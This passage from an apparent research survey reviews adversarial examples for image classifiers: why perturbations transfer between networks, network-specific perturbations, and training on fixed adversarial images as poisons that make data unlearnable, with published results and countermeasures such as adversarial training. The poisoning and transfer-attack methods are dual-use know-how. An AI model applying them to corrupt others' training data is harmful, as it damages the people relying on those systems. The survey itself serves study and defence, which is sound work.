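A's accuracy falls to 6.1%, but B's falls only to 69.7%. The networks use 60 features each and share 20 of them, so cos θ = 20/60 = 1/3. The attack therefore moves B's sum by 8, a third of the 24 that a white-box attack would achieve.

With twice the budget, the same attack would move B's sum by 16 and cut B's accuracy to 30.3%. If a white-box perturbation of size r is just enough to fool B, one computed from A needs a size of about r / cos θ to do the same. This is one reason transfer rates depend so heavily on the budget.

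Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost at right angles, even though untargeted attacks transferred between them. This may be because a very small perturbation in the right direction often fools a standard network. If 0.5/255 in the best direction would fool it, then an attack at 16/255 can work even if the cosine between its direction and the best one is only about 1/32, as long as the linear approximation holds.

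Transfer between two networks often depends on the direction, even though the cosine is the same both ways. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Wu, Zhu and colleagues made untargeted perturbations on ImageNet with 5 steps and a budget of 15 on the 0–255 scale. Perturbations made on DenseNet121 fooled VGG13 on 58.7% of images, while those made on VGG13 fooled DenseNet121 on only 15.9%. Wu and colleagues argue that similarity between networks can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric.

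The second factor in the formula is the length of the receiving network's gradient. In *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) use differences in gradient length to explain why perturbations transfer better in one direction than the other between networks of the same architecture. They also trained pairs of networks jointly and found that a simple change to the training reduced transfer within a pair, which is better evidence for the role of the angle than a correlation would be.

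Transfer can also be asymmetric when one network uses more features than the other. In the toy problem, an attack on a network C that adds up all 100 weak features reduces A's accuracy to 6.1%, the same as a white-box attack on A. The attack on A is less effective against C, reducing its accuracy from 97.7% to 34.5%. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes the extreme case of two models that use separate features. An attack on one would not affect the other, but an attack on a third model that uses all the features should still work on both.

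Which similarities between networks matter for transfer also depends on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares two attacks on networks that recognise faked images. One transferred mainly between detectors with the same underlying architecture, while the other depended more on shared pretraining and training data. Low transfer is therefore weak evidence that the receiving network is robust, because the source network may be a poor match for it.

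### Measuring the two parts

If the own parts of different networks are unrelated, averaging the gradients of n networks leaves s unchanged and shrinks the rest by a factor of about √n. He, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, used this idea on CIFAR-10. They attacked one ResNet18, then attacked the average of nine copies trained from other random weights, and took the second perturbation as an estimate of the shared direction. Subtracting the component of the first perturbation that lies along this direction leaves the source's own part. They tested all three perturbations on five further copies, with a budget of about 4/255:

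| Perturbation | Images fooled, source network | Images fooled, five new copies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 46.7% |
| Shared part | 63.7% | 59.5% |
| Own part | 60.2% | 20.3% |

The source network's own part of the perturbation is nearly as good as the original perturbation at fooling the source, but it fools the new copies less than half as often. It also makes up most of the original perturbation. It was about 3.4 times as long as the shared part, so the original's cosine with the shared direction was only 0.28.

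The separation is imperfect. The network-specific part of the perturbation transferred at a rate of 29.2% when He and colleagues estimated the shared direction from three networks and 20.3% when they used ten, so using more than ten would probably lower the rate further. They also trained every network for only ten epochs and included no random-noise control, so some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to shared features.

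They then split the shared part again by averaging over four architectures. With DenseNet121 as the source, the component tied to the architecture fooled new DenseNets on 43.1% of images and the other architectures on 26.0%. The component common to all the architectures fooled new DenseNets on 57.2% of images and the other architectures on 55.7%. A perturbation can thus be shared by every copy of one architecture and still be much less effective on other architectures, which fits the high transfer between twins in earlier studies.

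Features 1 to 40 in the toy problem predict the label even though B doesn't use them, so the own part isn't necessarily a defect. A perturbation may also exploit a peculiarity of one network's parameters that corresponds to no pattern in the data, which is what "network-specific perturbation" means here. Both kinds can fail to transfer, so a low transfer rate isn't enough to distinguish them.

### An attack designed not to transfer

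Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to find network-specific perturbations deliberately. His attack needs the network to be fooled, f, and an ensemble of other networks f₁, f₂, … trained for the same task. It looks for a perturbation that moves f to the target class t while the ensemble keeps the true label y:

minimise L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

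Ordinary PGD optimises this loss. A direction that also misleads the ensemble raises the second term, so PGD favours directions that affect only f.

Nakkiran trained f and ten ensemble members, all ResNet-18s, on CIFAR-10, each from new random weights. He then tested the perturbed images on another newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack. An attack succeeds if the network assigns the image to the same target class.

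| Attack | Success on f | Success on the new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Almost every image has a perturbation within the usual size limit that fools one network but rarely fools a copy trained with a different random seed. Ordinary PGD did not reveal this because its objective does not penalize directions that the networks share.

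The 0.8% is much lower than the rate He and colleagues got by subtraction, partly because their test counted any change of answer. The attacks also differ, since subtraction only removes a shared component, whereas Nakkiran's second term rewards adding evidence for the true class that other networks recognise. Some of his perturbations may therefore combine a network-specific push towards t with a shared push back towards y, so the near-zero transfer rate doesn't mean that they contain nothing shared. They still show that the network-specific push exists, because f reaches t despite the second term.

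A perturbation's failure on eleven other networks also doesn't prove that there is no real pattern behind it, since f might have learned a real feature that the others missed. As further evidence against a real pattern, Nakkiran reports that new networks trained on the perturbed images, relabelled with the target class, did not learn to classify clean images.

Ilyas and colleagues, whose paper he was answering, accepted the result. They replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing the network-specific ones would leave the others.

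Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data contain no fragile pattern to exploit. The images are the size of CIFAR-10 pictures and either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel. A random 10% are mislabeled. A simple linear classifier separates the two kinds by brightness, even if an attacker shifts every pixel by almost 0.9.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost all test images. The network had been robust after one pass through the training data. His explanation is that the network first learns the brightness rule and then has to fit the mislabelled images. A white square labelled "black" differs from its neighbours only in its noise, so the network can fit it only by changing its output steeply over very short distances.

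The example shows that a vulnerability can come from training rather than from the data's real patterns, but it doesn't test transfer. Two networks that fit the same mislabelled images might acquire some of the same weaknesses, and a perturbation could then transfer between them without relying on any useful feature.

### How often ordinary attacks exploit one network's peculiarities

Nakkiran's attack has to look for network-specific perturbations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, asked how often ordinary PGD produces them without trying. For each attacked network they trained four more with the same design and method but different random seeds, and averaged the class probabilities of the four. Their measure compares this average, f̃, before and after the perturbation:

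score = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x + δ) ) / ρ.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the average distance between clean images from the original class and those from the class the attack reached. A score near 0 means the other networks' output barely changes when the perturbation is added, and a score of 1 means it changes as much as it does, on average, between clean images from the two classes.

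Crawford and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of targeted PGD and scored only the successful attacks:

| ℓ∞ budget | Network's accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Small perturbations mostly exploit weaknesses that the other networks lack, while perturbations at the usual budget of 8/255 almost never do. The percentages have different denominators because the attack succeeds on more images at larger budgets. At 1/255 it succeeds on a minority of images, so low-scoring examples make up roughly 18% of the test set. At 3/255 it succeeds on nearly all images, and low-scoring examples make up about 36% of the test set.

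Nakkiran found network-specific perturbations for nearly every image at 8/255, so the table doesn't mean that they disappear at that budget. PGD keeps lowering the loss after the network is fooled, and with a larger budget it also picks up features that networks share.

A perturbation can also score low because it is small. It may point in a shared direction and fool a network that was nearly undecided, yet hardly change the output of four networks that were confident. The score doesn't separate this case from a network-specific perturbation. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two types rather than a sharp division.

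Between adversarially trained networks, the change occurs at larger perturbation budgets. The share below 0.10 was 36.6% at 8/255, 24.5% at 16/255 and 3.5% at 32/255.

Another test used random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, the kind of changes most training programs apply to images. A network trained with these changes learns to give the same answer before and after them, so a perturbation that relies on features of the data should survive them too. Crawford and colleagues made one set of adversarial images with ordinary PGD at 16/255 and another with Nakkiran's method, which makes perturbations that don't transfer. After the random changes, the network still classified 95.1% of the PGD images as the target class. It did so for only 3.9% of the images made with Nakkiran's method, and it classified 85.7% of them as their true class.

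This fits the idea that the perturbations that don't transfer depend on an exact arrangement of pixel values. But the comparison is slightly unfair, because Nakkiran's method also pushes the image towards its true class on other networks, which could help restore the right answer once the network-specific part of the perturbation fails. A cleaner test would apply the same changes to low-scoring images from ordinary PGD.

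### Sharp regions of the loss

If a slight rotation undoes a perturbation, the perturbed image probably sits in a narrow region where the network gives the wrong answer. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss for the target class around individual adversarial images along two random directions. The loss rose steeply on all sides of a sharp minimum around low-scoring examples, but around high-scoring ones it curved about as gently as it does around natural images.

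Plots of a few examples are only suggestive, but they also changed the training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters themselves shift slightly:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ + e, x, y) over all ‖e‖ < ρ ].

In this formula, ρ is the largest allowed shift in the parameters, and the images stay clean. With SAM, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255 and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. Accuracy under attack at 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%.

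SAM did not protect the shared features. Crawford and colleagues perturbed images along the ensemble's gradient instead of the attacked network's, and recorded how large the perturbation had to be before the attacked network gave a wrong answer. The average was 0.013 per pixel, or about 3.3/255, both with and without SAM. For an adversarially trained network it was 0.051, or about 13/255. Attacks at 1/255 rarely use shared features because, on most images, exploiting them takes a larger change.

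Wu and colleagues found in 2018 that a rough loss surface around the image harms transfer, and they proposed averaging the source network's gradient over the image's immediate neighbourhood before each step. Averaging tends to cancel rapid local fluctuations and preserve directions that matter throughout the neighbourhood. The resulting perturbations transferred better on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) describes a way of adjusting a source network to agree more closely with another network. The adjusted source produced perturbations in flatter regions of the loss, although the attack was plain PGD, which does not search for flat regions.

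### Shared directions in image space

One explanation for why the same perturbation can fool two networks is that each image has many directions in which a small step fools a given network. If there are enough of these directions, the two networks are likely to have some in common.

Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many directions, all at right angles to one another, can fool a network. Suppose a step along the gradient fools it using only a fraction α of the budget. If the loss is roughly linear, a full-budget step also fools it in up to 1/α² such directions. For example, if a fifth of the budget is enough, there are up to 25 of them.

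Tests of these directions used small networks trained on MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 5. For two fully connected networks, an average of 44 directions per image fooled the source network, and 25 of these also fooled the receiving network. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the source network 99% of the time and the receiving network 89% of the time. Fewer directions transferred between two convolutional networks, where 15 fooled the source network and only 2 of those also fooled the receiving network.

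A second set of measurements compared the distances from an image to each network's decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the image. In the source's adversarial direction, for example, the source's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and another standard network's boundary was only 0.32 from the source's. A perturbation that only just crosses the source's boundary may therefore stop short of the other network's, like many of Szegedy and colleagues' minimal perturbations. A perturbation of length 5 on an MNIST image is about 0.18 per pixel, three times the size of those minimal perturbations, so the high rates come from allowing large perturbations.

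Some shared directions can be computed without any network. Tramèr and colleagues took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7 and shifted each digit towards the other class's average, by an ℓ2 distance of 4. This reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves that directions which fool many classifiers at once exist for linear classifiers and for large classes of two-layer networks. It also proves that directions found on the two-layer networks transfer to linear classifiers, while the reverse need not hold.

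Whether two models share adversarial directions depends on which features they learn, as Tramèr and colleagues showed by altering images of the digits 3 and 7. On the original images, perturbations transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. This made the product of the two pixels a perfect indicator of the digit, which a quadratic model can compute but a linear model can't. Both models were still easy to fool, the quadratic one by changing the two pixels, but neither model's perturbations worked on the other.

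A newer geometric account explains less about transfer. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) generated images that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to a given class with over 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural images of one class vary in about 20 or fewer. A region that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to any natural image, which would explain why every image has adversarial examples. But two networks could both have such regions and still differ in which nearby images those regions contain.

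### Features stored in overlapping directions

Other accounts start inside the network. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, model an image as a combination of a few patterns out of a large set of d, with about k present at a time. They prove that when gradient descent trains a two-layer network on such data, many neurons end up with one main pattern and a small amount of all the others:

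neuron j ≈ Mⱼ + c · (k/d) · Σ wᵢMᵢ.

Mᵢ is the i-th pattern, wᵢ is its weight in determining the label, and c is a constant. Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum a "dense mixture". A natural image contains only a few of the patterns, so the mixture hardly responds to it. A perturbation can add a small amount of every pattern, each with the right sign, so that the small terms add up. For the same length, the response can be about √d times as large.

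The direction of the mixture depends on the data and the labels, not on the network's random starting weights. The theory therefore predicts that one perturbation will fool every network trained this way, even with unlimited training data. This fits the almost complete transfer between standard twins on CIFAR-10. But the theory leaves out the part of the gradient specific to each network, so it can't explain Nakkiran's perturbations. The experiments with deeper networks examine how adversarial training changes neurons rather than whether attacks transfer.

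In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the patterns themselves are at right angles, and only the neurons mix them. Under the superposition hypothesis, by contrast, a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly activates or suppresses others. This interference is usually harmless because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together.

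Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in small models that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They found indirect signs of the same effect in ResNet18, where superposition can't be measured directly. They suggest that superposition could also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, but they ran no transfer experiments.

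The simplest network in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) receives separate evidence for each class, compresses it into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and then identifies the class with the most evidence. The paper proves that the best attack on this network depends only on the angles between the feature directions. If the whole arrangement of feature directions in one network is a rotated copy of the arrangement in another, both networks have the same best attack.

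A small example shows what happens when the arrangements differ. Suppose two networks each place five class directions evenly around a circle. Going round, network A has them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and network B in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. An attacker wants to raise the score of class 2 relative to class 1. The best change to each piece of evidence is proportional to these numbers:

| Evidence for class | Network A | Network B | Product |
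|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | −1.81 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.12 | −1.12 | −1.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.12 | 1.12 | −1.25 |

The attack on A raises the evidence for class 3, whose direction lies next to that of class 2. In B, class 3 lies next to class 1, so the same change works against the attacker. The products sum to zero, so the attack on A does not change the gap between B's scores for classes 1 and 2. Although the two networks have the same classes and the same amount of overlap, an attack on either one leaves this gap unchanged in the other.

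Stevinson and colleagues used the training data to control how networks arranged their features. When evidence for each class occurred independently, networks with different random seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in linked pairs, the arrangements were partly alike and 33% transferred. When links among all the classes fixed their order around the circle, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. In a version with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

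These transfer rates come from the artificial task, and the evidence for image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had 2 dimensions for the 10 classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. In both cases, networks with different seeds arranged the classes similarly, as the theory requires for attacks to transfer between them. But the weak correlation in the wider layer suggests that other causes of vulnerability matter more when a network has enough dimensions, and Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause.

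## Training on fixed adversarial images with their true labels

A perturbation that fools several networks contains patterns that all of them use. A new network can learn the same patterns in training, and what it learns from them depends on the label. When the images keep their true labels, the fooled networks associate the added patterns with a different class from the labeled one.

An experimenter can measure the effect by perturbing every training image once with a frozen source network, training a new network from scratch on only the perturbed images, and testing it on clean images. Two controls help interpret the result. The first is a network trained on images with random noise of the same size. The second is the new network's accuracy on the clean originals of its training images, which distinguishes a failure to generalise from a failure to recognise clean images at all.

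### The toy problem, learned backwards

In the toy problem, the attack turns each weak feature's mean from 0.2y to −0.2y and leaves the strong feature's sign alone. In the perturbed training set, which keeps the true labels, a positive weak feature is therefore evidence for y = −1. The best classifier for this data answers with the sign of

−S + 5.5 · sign(s).

The rule is right on 98.8% of perturbed examples, so nothing looks wrong during training. On clean data, S has mean 20y, so the weak features push the answer 20 units the wrong way on average, while the strong feature pushes it at most 5.5 units the right way. When the strong feature is right, the rule succeeds only if the noise exceeds 1.45 standard deviations, which happens 7.4% of the time. When the strong feature is wrong, the rule succeeds 0.5% of the time. Clean accuracy is therefore 0.9 × 7.4% + 0.1 × 0.5% ≈ 6.7%, far below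 the 50% that guessing would give.

The damage depends sharply on the budget used to make the set:

| Budget | Mean of each weak feature in training | Clean accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2y | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1y | 98.1% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 0.3 | −0.1y | 16.6% |
| 0.4 | −0.2y | 6.7% |

At a budget of 0.2, the attack already cuts the source's accuracy to 66.7%, but a classifier trained on the resulting data merely ignores the weak features and gets 90% accuracy from the strong one. Fooling the source takes a smaller budget than reversing what a new classifier learns from the data.

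*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) analyses almost the same problem and also considers the opposite shift, which exaggerates the weak features instead of reversing them. It proves that both shifts raise the error on clean data and that reversal always raises it more. With the numbers used here, exaggeration would still leave clean accuracy at 98.3%.

### What happens with real images

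Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons*, reported the main result in a short workshop paper. Training on an untargeted set at 8/255 reduced a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%. The full study by Fowl and colleagues adds smaller budgets, ImageNet and the targeted version. All the sets below came from a ResNet-18 source, and the figures are clean accuracies of new networks:

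| Data and new network | Trained on clean images | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.56% | 40.14% | 6.25% | 23.79% | 7.25% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 92.24% | 52.97% | 10.98% | 28.49% | 7.03% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 92.31% | 33.99% | 6.11% | 20.53% | 7.15% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.56% | 45.07% | 36.63% | 3.57% | 1.45% |

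On ImageNet the untargeted sets are much less harmful. Fowl and colleagues found that untargeted attacks can push most images towards a few classes. The same added pattern then appears under many labels and doesn't help a new network predict any of them, so the network may not learn to use it. In the targeted version, each pattern appears under only one label.

The untargeted figures also somewhat overstate the method's typical effect, because Fowl and colleagues say that results vary a good deal with the random start of the attack and that they quote one of the better ones. Other groups have found slightly weaker effects. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reports 8.2% accuracy from rerunning the targeted version with the published code, and Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, got 11.21% from a set of this type. The method therefore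 doesn't always push accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing, but accuracy near 10% seems easy to reproduce.

The strength of the attack also matters. When the training images were made with 50 steps of PGD instead of 250, the ResNet-18 reached 16.53% accuracy, and with the one-step FGSM it reached 76.35%. The source architecture made less difference. Training sets made on a VGG19, a ResNet-50, a MobileNetV2 or a small convolutional network all left the ResNet-18 below 19%.

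A robust source model, on the other hand, produced a nearly harmless training set, and the ResNet-18 trained on it reached 81.79% accuracy. The same happens in the toy problem, where a robust classifier uses only the strong feature. An attacker following its gradient leaves the weak features unchanged, so they keep the same relationship to the labels in the training set.

### Why it resembles training on wrong labels

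The full study attributes this result to useful features of the wrong class in the perturbed images, and the evidence for that explanation is fairly good. The workshop paper also argued that the images contain such features, but its abstract leaned toward a different explanation, that perturbed images are too unlike clean ones for anything learned from them to apply to clean images.

The new ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of its perturbed training images correctly, but only 6.16% of their clean originals. Random guessing would get about 10% right, so the network had learned something that works very well on the perturbed images but systematically misleads it on the clean ones, as in the toy problem.

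The new network's errors on clean test images also matched the rule used to attack the source network, even though the two networks were trained separately. When Fowl and colleagues perturbed all dogs towards cat and kept the label "dog", the new network classified clean cats as dogs.

Nakkiran had predicted this in 2019 from the relabelled experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They perturbed every image, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, towards the next class in numerical order and labelled it as that class. A new network trained on these images classified 43.7% of clean test images correctly. Lowering every training label by one restores the true labels. Training doesn't depend on what the classes are called, so the network's predictions also move down by one. It will therefore classify 43.7% of clean images as the class before the right one, with cats classified as birds and dogs as deer.

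Wrong labels do this much harm only if they are consistently wrong. A network trained on random labels would have nothing to learn and would end up near 10% accuracy. A fixed rule, such as labelling every cat as a dog, is as easy to learn as the true labels, and a network that learned it perfectly would score close to zero. In a fixed adversarial set, only the added patterns are mislabelled, while the visible object still matches its label, as the strong feature does in the toy problem. The trained network still follows the patterns over the object, which suggests that standard training relies on them more than on the parts of the picture a person would use.

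The account also implies that the damage should be limited to networks that can learn the added patterns. Zhu and colleagues trained seven other networks on their Fowl-type set, which they had made with a ResNet-18. Some of the results are:

| New network | Trained on clean images | Trained on the Fowl-type set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 11.21% |
| ViT-B | 90.92% | 24.21% |
| LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 80.68% | 31.38% |
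| Three-layer fully connected network | 62.12% | 61.03% |
| Two-layer fully connected network | 56.15% | 55.78% |

The two-layer network loses almost nothing, presumably because the patterns that a ResNet-18 finds useful are invisible to it.

Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. They estimated it between a trained network's internal features for clean images and its features for perturbed ones. It was 0.71 for clean training data, 0.67 for random noise and 0.59 for the Fowl-type set. Across many kinds of harmful training set, larger drops in mutual information went with larger losses of accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78). A drop shows that the two sets of features are less closely related, but it doesn't explain why the network would call a clean cat a dog in particular. The two explanations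 are compatible, and the wrong-label one makes the more specific prediction.

### Random noise does little harm

The size of the perturbations alone doesn't explain the drop in clean accuracy, because random noise with the same budget does less damage. Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with random noise at 8/255, and it reached 90.52% accuracy on clean images, a loss of about four points. In a similar experiment by Zhu and colleagues, accuracy fell only 0.3 points, from 94.45% to 94.11%.

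In the toy problem, suppose random noise moves every weak feature up or down by 0.4. Each feature's mean stays at 0.2y, so it is still evidence for the same label, but weaker evidence because its standard deviation grows from 1 to about 1.08. The best classifier for the noisy data gives the weak features slightly less weight, and its accuracy on clean data is still 98.8%.

A larger experiment that people sometimes cite for the same point is weak evidence about a fixed set that contains no clean images. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on images with strong Gaussian noise, and its clean accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 74.2%. But they drew each image's noise level uniformly between 0 and 0.4, so about one image in thirteen had a level below 0.03 and was nearly clean. They also drew new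 noise for every batch. The CIFAR-10 controls are therefore the better comparison.

### A baseline that looks similar but isn't

Wen, Rios and Itti (2020), in *Beneficial Perturbation Network for Defending Adversarial Examples*, proposed a defence and compared it with an ordinary network trained "on only adversarial examples". The ordinary network's results are easy to mistake for results about fixed sets:

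| Data | Trained on clean images, tested on clean | Trained on adversarial images, tested on clean | Trained on adversarial images, tested on adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.01% | 95.54% | 99.01% |
| FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | 89.17% | 65.64% | 91.49% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) | 64.30% | 18.67% | 68.52% |

Wen and colleagues used FGSM to make the examples against the same network that was training on them, not a separate frozen one, so their experiment is closer to adversarial training than to Fowl and colleagues' procedure. The budget was 0.3, or about 76/255, more than nine times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. They note that this budget makes FashionMNIST images hard for people to classify.

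The size of the budget probably explains much of the difference between the three rows. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white. A change of 0.3 leaves a black pixel (0) at or below 0.3 and a white pixel (1) at or above 0.7, so a network can undo the attack by treating everything below 0.5 as black and the rest as white. Ford and colleagues note that robust MNIST networks seem to learn such a threshold. Images of clothes and photographs have many intermediate shades that no threshold can recover.

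The last column suggests a second cause. On TinyImageNet, the network does better on attacked images than a clean-trained network does on clean ones, which would be odd if the attack only made the images harder. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and its single step leaves a simple pattern. The network may have learned to infer the label from that pattern, which is missing from clean images. Its 18.67% accuracy on clean images is still far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so there is no sign that it learned to systematically choose the wrong class.

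### Making data unlearnable

Fowl and colleagues' method is one of several for making "unlearnable examples", altered images that look normal but spoil any network trained on them. An earlier method, error-minimising noise, changes each image to lower the training loss, which leaves a network little to learn from the picture. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet-18 trained on images altered this way reached 19.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.25% for their own method.

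They also tried the method on faces. They altered the photographs of 50 people, mixed them with unaltered photographs of 10,525 others, and trained a recognition network on everything. Accuracy on the 50 people fell from 86% to 8%.

That test altered all the training photographs of the people it was meant to protect. Protection is much weaker if the training set also includes some clean images of the same classes. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports that with 5% of CIFAR-10 left clean, networks trained on variants of the Fowl sets recovered to 82.1% accuracy (targeted) and 84.2% (untargeted). Fowl and colleagues got 85.34% with 10% clean images, against 82.30% for a network trained on that clean tenth alone, so adding the altered images raised accuracy only slightly.

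The toy problem predicts this incorrectly. With 5% clean examples in the training data, its best classifier would be right on only about 9% of clean data, because the features don't show whether an example has been altered. Real networks can probably distinguish altered images from clean ones, since an attack leaves traces that ordinary photographs lack, so they can learn a separate rule for each kind.

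### Undoing the damage

A person who publishes altered images can't change them later, while anyone who collects them is free to try new ways of training. Fowl and colleagues tested several on their targeted CIFAR-10 set at 8/255:

| Countermeasure | What it does | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Adds noise within the same budget | 6.55% |
| Cutout | Blanks out part of each image | 8.11% |
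| CutMix | Pastes in a patch from another image | 10.09% |
| Gaussian smoothing | Blurs the image | 11.94% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images and their labels | 15.86% |
| DPSGD | Limits and adds noise to the training gradients | 24.61% |
| Adversarial training | Attacks the new network afresh at each step | 83.01% |

Only adversarial training comes close to the 94.56% accuracy of training on clean data. It should help because, as Tao and colleagues prove, a network's error on clean data can't exceed its adversarial error on the altered data, as long as the training budget is at least as large as the one used to alter the images. Each clean image then lies within the training budget of its altered copy, so a network that gives the right answer everywhere within that distance of the copy must also be right on the original.

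In practice a smaller budget can be enough. Zhu and colleagues varied it for sets made at 8/255. MI-UE is their own new method, which pulls a network's features for images of the same class close together:

| Budget in adversarial training | Clean images | Fowl-type set | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 11.21% | 9.95% |
| 2/255 | 91.95% | 22.48% | 17.39% |
| 4/255 | 89.77% | 88.14% | 31.79% |
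| 6/255 | 87.54% | 85.48% | 45.55% |
| 8/255 | 85.10% | 82.70% | 70.56% |

At 4/255, adversarial training on the Fowl-type set gives accuracy less than two points below adversarial training on clean images. The jump in accuracy between 2/255 and 4/255 has a parallel in the toy problem. The altered weak features there have mean −0.2y, so under adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 they still predict the label with their signs reversed, and clean accuracy is 16.6%. With a budget of 0.2, the training attack can cancel them completely, so the classifier relies on the strong feature and clean accuracy returns to 90%. Both thresholds are half the original budget, but this is partly coincidence, because the threshold in the toy problem depends on how the budget compares with the features' mean.

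Newer sets resist adversarial training better, as the MI-UE column shows. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes another set, on which adversarial training reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% lower than training on the original images. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy anyway, which probably explains some of that gap.

Purification, which cleans the images before training, worked well on eight other kinds of unlearnable set in Zhu and colleagues' tests. A method based on simple image compression restored accuracy to between 81% and 83%, and one that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, restored it to between 85% and 89%. The same treatments gave 82.71% and 89.15% on clean data, so they removed most of the harm but also lowered accuracy themselves. Fowl-type sets were not among the eight. They may well respond the same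 way, but we can't assume so because blurring failed in the earlier table.

A collector can also start from a network pretrained on other images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and got between 23% and 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with six existing kinds of unlearnable set, compared with 84.10% with clean data. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that freezing the early layers helps. Freezing the first two of a ResNet-18's four blocks gave 43% to 79% accuracy with five kinds of unlearnable set, compared with 12% to 18% when training from scratch.

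These comparisons also leave out Fowl-type sets, for which the result is harder to guess. Li and colleagues bring the pretrained ResNet-18 back down to 14.40% by tying each perturbation to a wrong class. Fowl and colleagues' targeted perturbations already point to a wrong class, so they might remain more effective on pretrained networks than the other older methods.

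## Training on fixed adversarial images relabelled with the target class

A network trained on adversarial images can learn to classify clean images if each training image is labelled with the class it was pushed towards, even though training on the same images with their true labels ruins the network. Ilyas and colleagues got 63.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images this way. They concluded that adversarial perturbations change patterns that really do predict the class, and they formally defined such patterns.

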